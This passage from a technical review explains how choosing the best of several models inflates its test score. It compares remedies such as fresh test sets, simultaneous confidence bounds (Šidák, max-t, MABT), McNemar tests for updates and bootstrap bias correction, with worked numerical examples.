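| Width of the interval | $1/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\log K / n}$ |

Splitting looks better in both rows, and its advantage grows with the number of candidates. But the coverage row compares only guaranteed coverage, and the paper does not establish how large the shortfall can be. The width row omits constants, which matter when there are only ten candidates.

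The drawback of splitting is that it can select a worse model. The reported score can differ from the best candidate's true value because of error in scoring the winner and because of regret. Rinaldo and colleagues show that in the worst case no method can estimate the best candidate's value with an error smaller than about $\sqrt{\log K/n}$. Under splitting, the error in scoring the winner is only about $1/\sqrt n$, so the regret must sometimes account for the rest. They call this the inference-prediction trade-off. The result shows that splitting sometimes selects a clearly worse model, but not how often. In the example with one better model, splitting raises the regret from 1.4 to 3.8 points.

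Rinaldo and colleagues consider it an open problem to avoid the loss by repeating the split many times and combining the intervals, because each split may select a different model and so have a different target. Estimating the winning score's error and correcting for it is not a reliable alternative. They prove that no estimate of that error's distribution from the same data is reliable across all nearby sets of true values, even when the data are normal and there are few candidates.

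### Looking at the test set again

The guarantee holds for only one use of the test set. If the winner scores poorly, and the developer then tries the runner-up on the same items and reports whichever did better, the test set has become a second selection set. With two equally good, independent models, the coverage of the one-sided bound drops from 95% to 90%. In an example constructed by Baygin and colleagues, 50 pipelines are compared on one 200-item test set, and the best scores 92.0% there but 86.0% on untouched data. This 6-point gap is plausible, since choosing the best of 50 equally good, independent models would produce a gap of about 5.5 points.

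The problem is worse when the developer uses the test results to design the next candidate. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. Picking the best of several changes and testing over many rounds both produce false improvements, even with new test items in every round, but standard corrections for the number of tests can deal with these. Reusing the items adds another problem, because later candidates then depend on the items through the earlier results, and the items are no longer an independent sample for judging those candidates.

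Sun and colleagues make reuse valid by restricting what the agent learns. It sees only whether the evaluator accepted or rejected each change, never the scores. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions, and there are only so many possible sequences. If the agent proposes $K$ changes per round and the evaluator has accepted $p$ of them before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. The method divides the 5% error allowance among all of them:

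$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}} .$$

With eight proposals per round, each comparison gets an allowance of 0.16% in the first round, but only about two in a billion by round ten, after two accepted changes. The evidence required therefore rises quickly, which shows the value of a fresh test set. In experiments lasting 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes that competing schemes accepted were not real improvements. The restricted scheme accepted no such changes, and its final systems were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. Those runs had 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation items, far more than most developers with scarce data could set aside.

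The amount of feedback a leaderboard gives also affects how large its test set must be. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that the necessary size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the leaderboard tracks a fixed number of criteria, but can grow with the square root if it tracks enough of them. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

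In practice, choosing a model on the test set often inflates its score only modestly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 configurations for one architecture, picked one by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the result significantly on every benchmark, but by less than the variation between random data splits. The ranking of architectures hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test set. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but a stable ranking doesn't make the confidence intervals valid. If every score is 2 points too high, the ranking stays the same, but every lower bound is also 2 points too high.

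### Reusing the selection items to test an update

The winner's inflated score is harmless when a developer chooses the best of several language models on a set of items, trains it further, and then tests whether the updated model is better than the selected one. Chen and Li (2026) show in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that the developer can reuse the selection items for this test, rather than follow the cautious practice of discarding them and running both models on new ones.

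The estimated gain is the updated model's score minus the selected model's score, so any luck in the selected model's score lowers the estimate. In the ten-model example, the winner scores about 86% although its true accuracy is 80%. An update that raises the true accuracy to 83%, but shares none of the winner's luck, would score about 83% on the same items and appear worse. The developer might therefore reject a good update, but is not more likely to accept a bad one.

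Reuse requires fewer new evaluations because the selected model's answers to the old items are already on file. Each old item needs one new evaluation, while each new item needs two. With 256 selection items and a budget of 256 new evaluations, reuse provides 256 paired comparisons and a fresh test provides 128. With a budget of 334, a hybrid of the 256 old items and 39 new ones provides 295 pairs, while a fresh test provides 167.

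The test counts the items on which the two models differ. Let $b$ be the number of repairs, where the selected model was wrong and the update is right, and $c$ the number of regressions, where it is the other way round. If the update is no better, each difference is a repair with a probability of at most one half. The probability of at least $b$ repairs is then at most

$$p(b,c) = 2^{-(b+c)} \sum_{r=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{r},$$

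and the developer accepts the update if this is 5% or less. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. With ten differences, nine repairs are enough ($p = 1.1\%$) and eight are not ($p = 5.5\%$). With fewer than five differences no result is enough.

Chen and Li prove that, for any winner that the update fails to improve, the probability of a false acceptance is at most 5%. Their proof uses the individual differences rather than the average bias, because a test can be too pessimistic on average and still accept too often. If an item is a repair rather than a regression, the selected model got it wrong instead of right, which makes that model less likely to have won the selection. Knowing that it won therefore makes many repairs less likely, and acceptance requires many repairs.

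The proof requires that the items are independent draws from one population, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that selection and the test use the same scoring. The developer must select the highest scorer, with a tie-breaking rule fixed beforehand, and must settle the training recipe for every possible update before seeing the selection results. The candidates may be correlated in any way. Chen and Li also show that breaking the condition on recipes can raise the false acceptance rate. In an artificial case with 19 items and two updates that are exactly as good as the original, the rate is 2.8% for either update alone, but 5.3% when the developer picks the update that does better on the reused items.

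The experiments covered 224 cohorts, each a complete cycle of training candidates, selecting one and updating it, using Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. In 112 historical cohorts, the task was to inflect Finnish and Turkish words. The other 112 followed a plan fixed in advance, with 64 on the same task and 48 on sorting bank customers' questions. Half of the updates in these planned cohorts used training recipes meant to make the model worse. Across the studies, the selected models' scores were too high by an average of 1.3 to 3.3 points. Only part of this error carried over to the updated models' scores, so reusing the selection data understated the gain from updating by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

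In the planned cohorts, reuse did not lead to better models than a fresh test with the same budget. The difference in average accuracy was −0.22 points for inflection (95% interval −0.72 to 0.27) and +0.23 for bank questions (−0.90 to 1.36). The useful updates in these cohorts brought gains of 10 to 12 points, which a fresh test usually detected. In the historical cohorts, reuse did better by 1.03 points, accepting 99 of 112 updates while the fresh test accepted 86. But that comparison was retrospective, and all 112 updates had improved accuracy on the test data, so any method that accepted more of them would have come out ahead. By Chen and Li's approximation, when the budget equals the number of selection items, the extra pairs are worth having only if the understatement is less than about 29% of the true gain.

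The guarantee also covers only one update at a time, so errors can accumulate over a series of updates. The test can show that an update improved performance, but it doesn't give a confidence interval for either model. The selected model's score on the reused items is still inflated, and the updated model's score may be too. To report the updated model's accuracy, a developer still needs fresh items or a correction for the selection.

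## Correcting for all the candidates at once

Selection has inflated the winning score, so a developer who runs a fresh test discards it. The developer can instead keep that score, compute a lower bound for every candidate on the same items, and set the bounds low enough that they are very probably all correct. Every item can then be used both to choose a model and to assess it.

### From all the candidates to the winner

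Let $L_1, \dots, L_K$ be lower bounds for the $K$ candidates. They are simultaneous 95% bounds if

$$P(L_k \le p_k \text{ for every } k) \ge 0.95 .$$

The winner $W$ is one of the $K$ candidates, so its bound holds whenever all the bounds hold. Therefore

$$P(L_W \le p_W) \;\ge\; P(L_k \le p_k \text{ for every } k) \;\ge\; 0.95 .$$

Rink and Brannath build their method on this argument, which Berk and colleagues had used in 2013 for regression coefficients. Like the argument for a fresh test set, it makes no assumption about the selection rule, but it also lets the developer change the choice after testing. In a single-model test, trying the runner-up on the same items breaks the guarantee. With simultaneous bounds, the developer may look at all the scores and bounds, drop the winner because its errors look dangerous, and report the runner-up's bound instead.

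The correction has two limits. The list of candidates must be complete before anyone looks at the results, because the $K$ bounds don't cover a model designed in response to those results. Also, the 95% is an average over all possible winners. A weak candidate usually needs luck to win, so when it wins, its bound may fail more than 5% of the time.

### Dividing the error allowance

The simplest way to get simultaneous bounds is to give each candidate an equal share of the 5% error allowance. The Bonferroni correction computes each bound at level $0.05/K$. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

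$$P(\text{some } L_k > p_k) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{0.05}{K} = 0.05 .$$

This holds however the candidates' scores depend on one another. If they are independent, the chance that all $K$ bounds hold is the product of the separate chances, and the Šidák correction picks the level that makes this product exactly 95%:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - 0.95^{1/K} .$$

The Šidák correction also remains valid under some forms of positive dependence. Its gain over Bonferroni is tiny. For ten candidates, the Šidák level is 0.512% and the Bonferroni level is 0.5%.

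In the ten-model example, the best model gets 86 of 100 items right, although every model has a true accuracy of 0.80. At the Šidák level of 0.0051, the multiplier $z$ rises from 1.645 to 2.568, and the Wald bound becomes

$$0.86 - 2.568\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{100}} = 0.771 .$$

The naive bound was 0.803, just above the true value, and the corrected bound was safely below it. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson bounds at the same level were even lower, at 0.749.

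Under the normal approximation, the Šidák correction gives exactly 95% coverage for ten equally good, independent candidates. With 100 items, the actual coverage depends on the formula. The corrected Wald bound exceeds the true accuracy of 0.80 when the winner gets at least 89 answers right, so it covers only 88% of the time. The other two formulas exceed it only from 91 correct answers and cover 97.7% of the time. The Wald formula's small-sample error is larger further out in the tail, where the correction moves the bound. For one fixed model, a Wald bound at the 0.51% level fails 1.3% of the time, more than twice as often as it should.

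The correction gives a higher bound here than splitting the items in half. A typical winner scores 86 out of 100 and gets a corrected Wilson bound of 74.9%, while a typical model in the split scores 40 out of 50 on its test half and gets a bound of 69.3%. Part of this advantage comes from the winner's inflated score, which offsets some of the correction. If one model clearly leads, its score is hardly inflated, but the correction is just as large. In the case with 400 items and one model at 0.90 against nine at 0.80, the naive interval already has 95% coverage. If the leader gets 360 items right, the Šidák correction still lowers its Wilson bound from 87.3% to 85.5%.

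Adding candidates lowers the bound slowly. The multiplier is 2.57 for ten candidates, 3.28 for a hundred and 3.88 for a thousand, so going from ten to a thousand puts the Wald bound about 50% further below the score.

### Correlated candidates

Both corrections treat ten candidates as ten separate chances of a lucky score, so the bound is much lower than necessary when the models make nearly the same predictions.

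A correction based on the maximum avoids this waste. Let $T_k = (\hat p_k - p_k)/\widehat{se}_k$ be candidate $k$'s luck in estimated standard errors, and give every candidate the bound $\hat p_k - c\,\widehat{se}_k$. Candidate $k$'s bound fails when $T_k > c$, so all the bounds hold together exactly when the largest $T_k$ is at most $c$. The right multiplier is therefore the $c$ for which

$$P\left(\max_k T_k \le c\right) = 0.95 .$$

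Statisticians call this the max-t correction. When the scores are more strongly correlated, the largest $T_k$ tends to be smaller, so $c$ can be smaller too. The table shows the effect for ten equally good candidates under the normal approximation, with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation | Max-t multiplier | Level per candidate | Distance of the Wald bound below a score of 86% | Coverage if the developer uses Šidák instead |
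|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 | 0.5% | 8.9 points | 95.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.28 | 1.1% | 7.9 points | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 1.9% | 7.2 points | 98.4% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% | 5.7 points | 99.5% |

The gain matters little unless the correlation is high. The correlation often is high, because developers commonly tune one algorithm over a grid of settings, and neighbouring settings produce very similar models.

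In practice, the joint distribution of the $T_k$ is unknown. Westfall and Young proposed in 1993 to estimate it with the bootstrap. Each resample draws whole items and keeps every candidate's predictions on them, so the resamples reproduce the correlation between candidates without a model for it.

### Multiplicity-adjusted bootstrap tilting

Multiplicity-adjusted bootstrap tilting (MABT) combines this correction with a bootstrap method that Efron introduced in 1981 for single intervals. Rink and Brannath designed MABT for developers with little data who want to evaluate several promising models instead of one.

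The developer first sets aside an evaluation set and uses the remaining items, the learning set, to train and compare all the candidates, for example by cross-validation. The developer then preselects several candidates rather than one. Rink uses two rules for this. One keeps the top 10% of candidates. The other keeps the best candidate and every other one whose cross-validation score is within one standard error of the best score, so the number kept depends on how close the scores are. The developer leaves out candidates that are unlikely to perform best because each additional model can only increase the correction.

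The developer then refits the preselected models on the whole learning set, predicts the labels of the evaluation items with each, and usually chooses the model with the best evaluation score. From here on, MABT needs no further training, only a table of which model got which evaluation item right.

MABT next estimates how strong the correction must be. It draws 10,000 resamples of the evaluation items and computes a test statistic for each model in each resample. This statistic is the difference between the model's resampled and original scores, divided by the standard error. To put all the models on the same scale, MABT replaces each statistic with its rank among that model's 10,000 values, expressed as a share between 0 and 1. It then records the largest share across the models in each resample. If the 95th percentile of these maxima is 0.985, for example, each model gets an adjusted level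 $\alpha_{\text{adj}}$ of 1.5%.

Tilting turns this level into a bound. To test whether the chosen model's true accuracy might be as low as some value $p_0$, one needs to know how its score would vary if $p_0$ were the truth. The ordinary bootstrap only imitates a world in which the observed accuracy is the true one. Tilting changes the weights of the items until the weighted accuracy equals $p_0$. With $x_i = 1$ if the model got item $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the weights are

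$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{\tau x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\tau x_j}} .$$

At $\tau = 0$ all items count equally. A negative $\tau$ gives less weight to the items that the model got right. In the ten-model example, with 86 items right and 14 wrong, $\tau = -0.61$ makes each correct answer count about 54% as much as a wrong one, which lowers the weighted accuracy from 86% to 77%. Of all the sets of weights that give 77%, this one is the closest to equal weights in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

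Drawing new resamples for every value of $\tau$ would take a long time, so MABT reuses the 10,000 it already has. If resample $b$ contains item $i$ a total of $M_{ib}$ times, it receives the weight

$$W_b(\tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(n\,w_i(\tau)\big)^{M_{ib}} ,$$

which is how much more probable that resample is under the tilted weights than under equal ones. A computer then searches for the $\tau$ at which a result at least as good as the observed one has probability $\alpha_{\text{adj}}$. The lower bound is the weighted accuracy at that point:

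$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(\tau)\, x_i .$$

For accuracy, the tilted data behave like tosses of a coin that lands on "right" with probability $p_0$, which is also the model behind the Clopper-Pearson bound. In this case, MABT mainly adds a level that reflects how similar the candidates are. Tilting is more useful for measures without a simple exact formula. It fails if the chosen model gets every evaluation item right, because the $x_i$ are then all equal and changing $\tau$ doesn't change the weights. Rink and Brannath suggest using the Clopper-Pearson bound in that case, which never arose in their simulations.

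### What Rink proves

Rink proves that the bounds for the $m$ preselected models have the right joint coverage in the limit:

$$P(L_j < \theta_j \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, m) \to 0.95 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty ,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the performance of trained model $j$ and $n$ is the number of evaluation items. The proof has three parts. First, the estimated level $\alpha_{\text{adj}}$ converges to the one that the true joint distribution would give. Second, tilted bounds at that correct level have joint coverage approaching 95%. Third, using the estimated level in place of the correct one makes no difference in the limit.

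The theorem requires independent evaluation items from one population and a fixed number of models. Each performance must be a smooth function of an average over items. Accuracy meets this condition, but the proof does not cover AUC, which compares pairs of items instead of averaging over single ones. The theorem also requires technical conditions taken from earlier work on tilting for a single model, which showed that the error in coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, against $1/\sqrt n$ for the Wald interval. Rink's joint result has no such rate, so a developer with 100 evaluation items needs simulations to find out how close the coverage will be to 95%.

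In the journal article on MABT, Rink and Brannath worked with resampled scores directly. In the thesis, Rink replaced them with test statistics, which the theorem requires. According to Rink, this change also brings coverage closer to 95% and raises the bounds slightly. Rink also tried using the normal distribution instead of the ranks to put the models on a common scale. Coverage was then 97.2%, compared with 95.2% for the ranks, and the bound was lower in most data sets, so Rink kept the ranks.

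### Results on simulated data

Rink's simulations use 300 items for learning and 100 for evaluation, and compare testing only the model with the best validation score, using a standard interval, with evaluating several preselected models and correcting for the choice among them with Šidák or MABT. Rink left out two methods that cross-validate on all the data, after testing separately how well their intervals cover the trained model's performance.

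The first group of simulations uses lasso regression, which shrinks small weights to zero. Each data set has 1,000 features that are unrelated to one another, and ten of them affect the label. The candidates are 100 lasso models with different amounts of shrinkage, and Rink preselects those within one standard error of the best. The second group uses random forests with 100 different settings, and Rink preselects the top 10%. Its data are more complicated: some features have curved effects, many are correlated, and 1% of the labels are wrong. Each group has 5,000 simulated data sets.

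| Method | Coverage, lasso | Mean tightness, lasso | Coverage, random forest | Mean tightness, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, Wald | 92.8% | 0.074 | 93.5% | 0.078 |
| One model, Wilson | 95.3% | 0.079 | 95.1% | 0.082 |
| One model, Clopper-Pearson | 96.0% | 0.083 | 95.9% | 0.085 |
| Several models, Wald with Šidák | 95.7% | 0.086 | 96.4% | 0.093 |
| Several models, Wilson with Šidák | 98.3% | 0.097 | 99.1% | 0.106 |
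| Several models, Clopper-Pearson with Šidák | 98.4% | 0.099 | 99.0% | 0.107 |
| Several models, MABT | 95.2% | 0.077 | 95.3% | 0.078 |

MABT's coverage is close to 95% in both settings. The Wilson bound with the Šidák correction covers the true value more than 98% of the time, and such overcoverage is expected when candidates are highly correlated. Replacing Šidák with MABT raises the average lower bound by 2.0 percentage points for the lasso and by 2.9 for random forests, and the MABT bound is higher whenever it covers the true value. The corrected Wald bound looks accurate in the lasso simulations only because the Wald formula makes the bound too high and the Šidák correction makes it too low, and these errors partly cancel.

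The single-model Wilson bound is a tougher comparison, because it also reaches 95% coverage and is much simpler. MABT's advantage over it in mean tightness is 0.2 points for the lasso and 0.4 for random forests. MABT's average lower bound is 70.8% against 70.4% for the lasso, and 66.9% against 66.1% for random forests. Among the runs in which MABT covered the true value, its bound was higher than the single-model Wilson bound in 55% of lasso runs and 60% of random forest runs.

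Some of that difference comes from choosing a slightly better model. The average true accuracy of the selected model rises from 78.3% to 78.5% for the lasso and from 74.3% to 74.6% for random forests. But the results vary across data sets. In the lasso simulations, evaluating several models led to a better one in 43% of data sets, an equally good one in 28%, and a worse one in 30%. For random forests, the selected model was better in 59% and worse in 36%.

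The simulations support MABT's coverage and show that a developer can compare several models on the evaluation set without getting a bound that is lower than the one a single-model test would give. They do not show a large gain over picking one model and computing a Wilson bound. The gain in the selected model's performance may be larger with less data, as it was in Rink and Brannath's simulations with 200 items in total.

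Rink and Brannath also tested AUC. MABT covered slightly more than 95% of the time, while the DeLong interval, the usual choice for AUC, fell clearly short of that level even for a single preselected model. So far, only the simulations support using MABT with AUC, since the theorem does not extend to it.

### Results on real data

Rink applied MABT to 33 data sets from OpenML, an online collection of machine learning tasks. The data sets contain between 522 and 45,312 items, with a median of 1,563. The candidates were random forests, and Rink repeated the analysis on each data set with ten random splits into learning and evaluation items. The forests were almost perfect on some easy tasks, so Rink added a small amount of noise to the labels.

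The average MABT bound was higher than the single-model Wilson bound in 30 of the 33 data sets. The median difference was 0.3 percentage points, and the largest was 6.5. The average MABT bound was higher than the single-model Wald bound in only 17 data sets, but the Wald bound's coverage fell short of 95% in the simulations.

These comparisons cannot show whether the bounds were correct, because Rink used all the items for learning and evaluation and held none out to estimate the true performance. A higher bound may simply be too high. The simulations make this less likely, but they used only two algorithms and two kinds of data. MABT did less well in the AutoML benchmark by Paraschakis and colleagues, which did hold out data for this estimate.

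The number of preselected models also affects the confidence bound. In an example by Rink and Brannath, lasso models classify breast tissue samples as malignant or benign, with 175 samples for evaluation. A single model with an accuracy of 96.0% has a Wilson lower bound of 92.8%. With six preselected models, MABT gives the same 92.8%, and the Šidák-corrected Wilson bound is 90.8%. With twelve models, the two bounds fall to 92.0% and 90.1%. The six extra models did not improve the best evaluation score, which could have offset this drop.

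A second medical example shows a much larger benefit. The data are 2,126 fetal heart rate recordings labelled by three obstetricians, and the task is to tell the 471 suspect or abnormal recordings from the 1,655 normal ones. Rink used the earliest 75% of the recordings for learning and the latest 25% (532) for evaluation. The candidates were 100 elastic net models, which are close relatives of the lasso.

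Nine models had cross-validation accuracies within one standard error of the best, between 93.0% and 93.5%. On the later recordings, their accuracies ranged from 72.9% to 83.5%. The model ranked first in cross-validation did worst of the nine on these recordings, and the one ranked seventh did best. Picking one model by cross-validation would have given a Wilson bound of 69.7%, whereas MABT gives 79.7% for the model that did best on the evaluation set.

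Most of this 10-point difference comes from choosing another model, and very little comes from how MABT computes the bound. The Wilson bound with an ordinary Šidák correction is already 79.0%. The example is therefore better evidence for evaluating several models than for MABT in particular.

The result also depends on how cross-validation divides the data. Rink repeated the cross-validation ten times and averaged the scores, a common way to make selection more stable. In one such run, the single-model Wilson bound was 75.5% and the MABT bound was 75.7%. In another, they were 69.7% and 75.8%. Preselection had dropped the model that scored 83.5% in both runs, and evaluating several models cannot recover the best one once it has been dropped. Over 100 such runs, the MABT bound was always higher than the single-model Wilson bound, and in ten of them, testing only one model would have lowered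 the reported bound by about six points. However, all 100 runs used the same evaluation recordings, so they are variations on a single example.

The large drop in accuracy suggests that the later recordings differed from the earlier ones. If so, cross-validation on the old data is a poor guide to which model will work on new data, so it helps to leave the final choice to the evaluation set. The bound applies only to recordings like those in the evaluation set, and future accuracy may fall below it if conditions keep changing. An accuracy of 80% is also unimpressive for this task, since labelling every recording normal would be right for 78% of the full data set.

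### A guarantee for the average kept model

Developers sometimes want to keep many candidates rather than one, and compare more than their average scores. For example, they may want to know how often each version of a language model takes longer than two seconds to respond. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) proposes a method that gives each kept model a band around its entire distribution of scores, so that the developer can read off the share of items below any threshold.

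The guarantee is weaker than a simultaneous one. It limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of kept models whose band misses the true distribution somewhere. If a developer keeps 1,000 models at a limit of 10%, up to 100 bands may be wrong on average, whereas simultaneous bounds at the same level would have a 90% chance of all being correct. But the guarantee holds for any rule for choosing which models to keep, any correlation between them, and any sample size, while MABT's theorem holds only as the sample size goes to infinity.

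Each band extends a fixed distance above and below the observed distribution. For one model and $n$ items, a band with an error chance of at most $a$ needs the distance

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/a)}{2n}} .$$

The remaining question is how small $a$ must be if the developer keeps $M$ of $K$ models and wants a false coverage rate of at most $\delta$. Farzaneh and Simeone answer it with e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. Let $E_k$ be the e-value against model $k$'s true distribution. They build the bands so that model $k$'s band misses only if $E_k \ge K/(\delta M)$. An indicator that equals 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise can never exceed $\delta M E_k / K$, so the share of wrong bands among the kept models satisfies

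$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k \text{ kept}} \mathbf{1}\{\text{band } k \text{ misses}\} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k \text{ kept}} \frac{\delta M}{K} E_k \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E_k .$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ on average. The number of kept models cancels, and the final sum runs over all the candidates, so this bound holds however the developer chose which models to keep.

The method works best when the developer keeps a large share of the candidates. In a simulation with 100 items and 1,000 of 2,000 models kept, the bands extended 0.179 to either side, compared with 0.223 under a Bonferroni correction and 0.122 without any correction. The uncorrected bands missed for 8% of the kept models, which is within the 10% limit, so this simulation shows little need for a correction. The need is clearer in a test of ten ways of getting a language model to write database queries,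 where five were kept and the uncorrected bands missed for 37% of them, compared with 8.7% for the corrected bands.

Farzaneh and Simeone report narrower bands than data splitting gives, but in several comparisons they chose the size of the split's test portion so that their method was certain to give narrower bands. In an experiment on wireless network settings with all the available data, splitting sometimes gave the better guarantee.

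If a developer keeps only the winner, the false coverage rate is the chance that the winner's band is wrong, which is what the developer needs to limit. But the band can then never be narrower than Bonferroni's. An e-value computed from a p-value $p$ is at most $1/p$, so it can reach the threshold $K/\delta$ only if $p$ is at most $\delta/K$, which is the Bonferroni level. With ten candidates, 100 items and a 5% limit, even the best calibration in the family that Farzaneh and Simeone use gives a band of 21 percentage points to either side, compared with 17 for Bonferroni.

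Picking the best of several models that were kept earlier is a second selection. Limiting the average share of wrong confidence intervals does not make the final model's interval reliable, because a model whose interval is wrong in its favor is more likely to be picked.

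## Resampling the selection step

Testing one model on fresh data and computing simultaneous bounds both require items that no candidate trained on. A developer with 50 or 100 items may not want to hold any out. The developer can instead use every item for both training and selection, then repeat the selection on resampled data to estimate how much it inflates the winning score.

### Training on all the data

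Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend retraining the winning configuration on all the items after cross-validation. This leaves no unused items for testing, but the developer can reuse the held-out predictions in the prediction matrix.

The winner's cross-validation score is an unreliable estimate on its own. Selection makes it too high, while the smaller training sets make it too low. Nobody can tell beforehand which error is larger, but the selection error usually is when there are few items and many configurations.

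The most direct correction is to bootstrap the whole analysis. The developer draws a new data set from the original one with replacement, repeats the training and selection on it, and scores the selected model on the items that were not drawn. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) explains that bootstrapping evaluates the process used to build a model, whereas a split sample evaluates one specific model.

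That process has to include the selection. Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, considers medical researchers who build several indices that predict survival from a patient's other illnesses, keep the best one, and report how much it improves on an established index. They commonly correct the winner's score for overfitting as if it had been the only index. In simulations, the resulting 95% intervals covered the true improvement 94% of the time with one candidate, but only 70% with a hundred. When the best of a hundred indices was really no better than the established one, this practice led to a claim of improvement about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. When Karim repeated the selection in every resample, coverage stayed near 92% however many candidates there were.

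Repeating the training as well takes a lot of computation. Paraschakis and colleagues tried 766 configurations, which require training 7,660 models for a single ten-fold cross-validation. Bootstrapping that analysis 1,000 times would require training 7.66 million more.

### The BBC algorithm

Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid this cost with bootstrap bias correction (BBC), which resamples the prediction matrix instead of the data. It repeats only the selection and trains no new models. With $N$ items, $C$ configurations and $B$ resamples (typically 1,000), the steps are:

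1. Cross-validate all the configurations and collect their held-out predictions in a matrix with $N$ rows and $C$ columns.
2. Draw $N$ rows with replacement. Some rows come up several times and others not at all.
3. Find the configuration with the best score on the drawn rows.
4. Score that configuration on the rows that did not come up.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $B$ scores. Their average is the performance estimate, and their 5th percentile is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

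A two-sided interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. In symbols, let $\Pi^{b}$ be the drawn rows in resample $b$ and $\Pi^{\setminus b}$ the rows left out. Then

$$j_b = \arg\max_{j}\ \text{score}\big(\Pi^{b}_{\cdot j}\big), \qquad L_b = \text{score}\big(\Pi^{\setminus b}_{\cdot j_b}\big), \qquad \hat L_{\text{BBC}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} L_b .$$

Here is a made-up matrix with six items and three configurations, X, Y and Z. The measure is accuracy, so each cell is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

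| Item | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 67% | 50% |

The developer selects X, which got five of the six items right. Now suppose the first resample consists of rows 2, 5, 2, 6, 3 and 6. On these rows X is right four times, Y five times and Z twice, so Y wins with 83%. Items 1 and 4 did not come up. Y got item 4 right and item 1 wrong, so this resample contributes a score of 50%. Two more draws work in the same way:

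| Rows drawn | Winner and its score on them | Rows left out | Winner's score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 2, 6, 3, 6 | Y, 83% | 1, 4 | 50% |
| 1, 3, 5, 1, 4, 5 | X, 100% | 2, 6 | 50% |
| 3, 4, 6, 2, 4, 3 | X, 83% | 1, 5 | 100% |

The winners average 89% on the rows used to select them and 67% on the rows left out. Six rows are far too few for a useful interval, since most resamples leave out only one, two or three.

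The developer can select by the highest score or by any other rule that a program can apply to the matrix, such as preferring the simplest configuration among those that score nearly as well as the best. But the program must repeat the rule on every resample, so BBC cannot account for a developer who drops a model because its errors look odd on a plot. A fresh test set and simultaneous bounds both allow for such a decision.

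Each column of the matrix combines predictions from several models, one per fold, so BBC works with AUC only if those predictions are on the same scale.

### What the average estimates

The drawn rows and the rows left out share no items. If the items are independent, a configuration that won through luck on the drawn rows has no such advantage on the others. In the ten-model example, where every model has a true accuracy of 80%, the BBC estimate therefore averages exactly 80%, while the winning score averages 86%.

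The estimate is less accurate when the candidates differ in quality. A resample of 100 items contains repeated rows, which make it about as noisy as 50 separate items, so the best model wins less often than it would on the full data. With one model at 0.90 and nine at 0.80, the winners of the resamples are only about as good as those chosen on half the items in the splitting example. BBC's estimate is then 2.4 points too low, while the uncorrected winning score is 1.8 points too high. BBC's error disappears when one configuration leads so clearly that it wins every resample, and BBC then correctly returns practically the same score as ordinary cross-validation.

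Karim also uses the bootstrap to estimate the inflation and subtract it. The usual estimate is the winner's score in a resample minus the same model's score on the original data, averaged over resamples. Karim notes that this bootstrap is delicate when candidates are exactly tied, and that this case still lacks a full proof. In the ten-model example, the original scores already contain luck, so in the resamples the luckiest model seems to have a real lead and the contest looks less close than it is. Under the normal approximation, the estimated inflation averages 4.4 points, while the true figure is 6.2.

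One remedy for ties is to draw fewer rows than there are items, which weakens the apparent leader's advantage. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues drew $N^{0.45}$ or $N^{0.95}$ rows, which is 7 or 79 rows out of 100. Small draws could overcorrect, making the estimates systematically too low and increasing their mean squared error.

### Why the interval tends to be too wide

A resample of $N$ rows misses any given item with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is close to 37% unless $N$ is very small. Each score $L_b$ is computed on only the missed items, little more than a third of the total, so it varies a lot. The percentiles describe the spread of these individual scores, but the reported estimate is the average of a thousand of them and is more stable.

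For one fixed configuration the effect is easy to calculate. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single item's score. The rows left out are a random subset of about $0.37N$ of the $N$ items, so their average varies between resamples with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{0.37N}\,(1-0.37) \approx 1.72\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N} .$$

The usual variance of an average over $N$ items is $\sigma^2/N$, so the spread is about 1.31 times too large. For an accuracy of 80% on 100 items, the lower bound is about 8.6 points below the estimate instead of 6.6. The bound falls below the true accuracy about 98.5% of the time rather than 95%, although there was no selection to correct for.

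Repeating the selection in each resample widens the interval further. Different configurations are selected in different resamples, so the percentiles also reflect differences between models, although the developer will use only one. Some of these configurations are worse than the one selected on the full data, and their scores reduce the lower bound.

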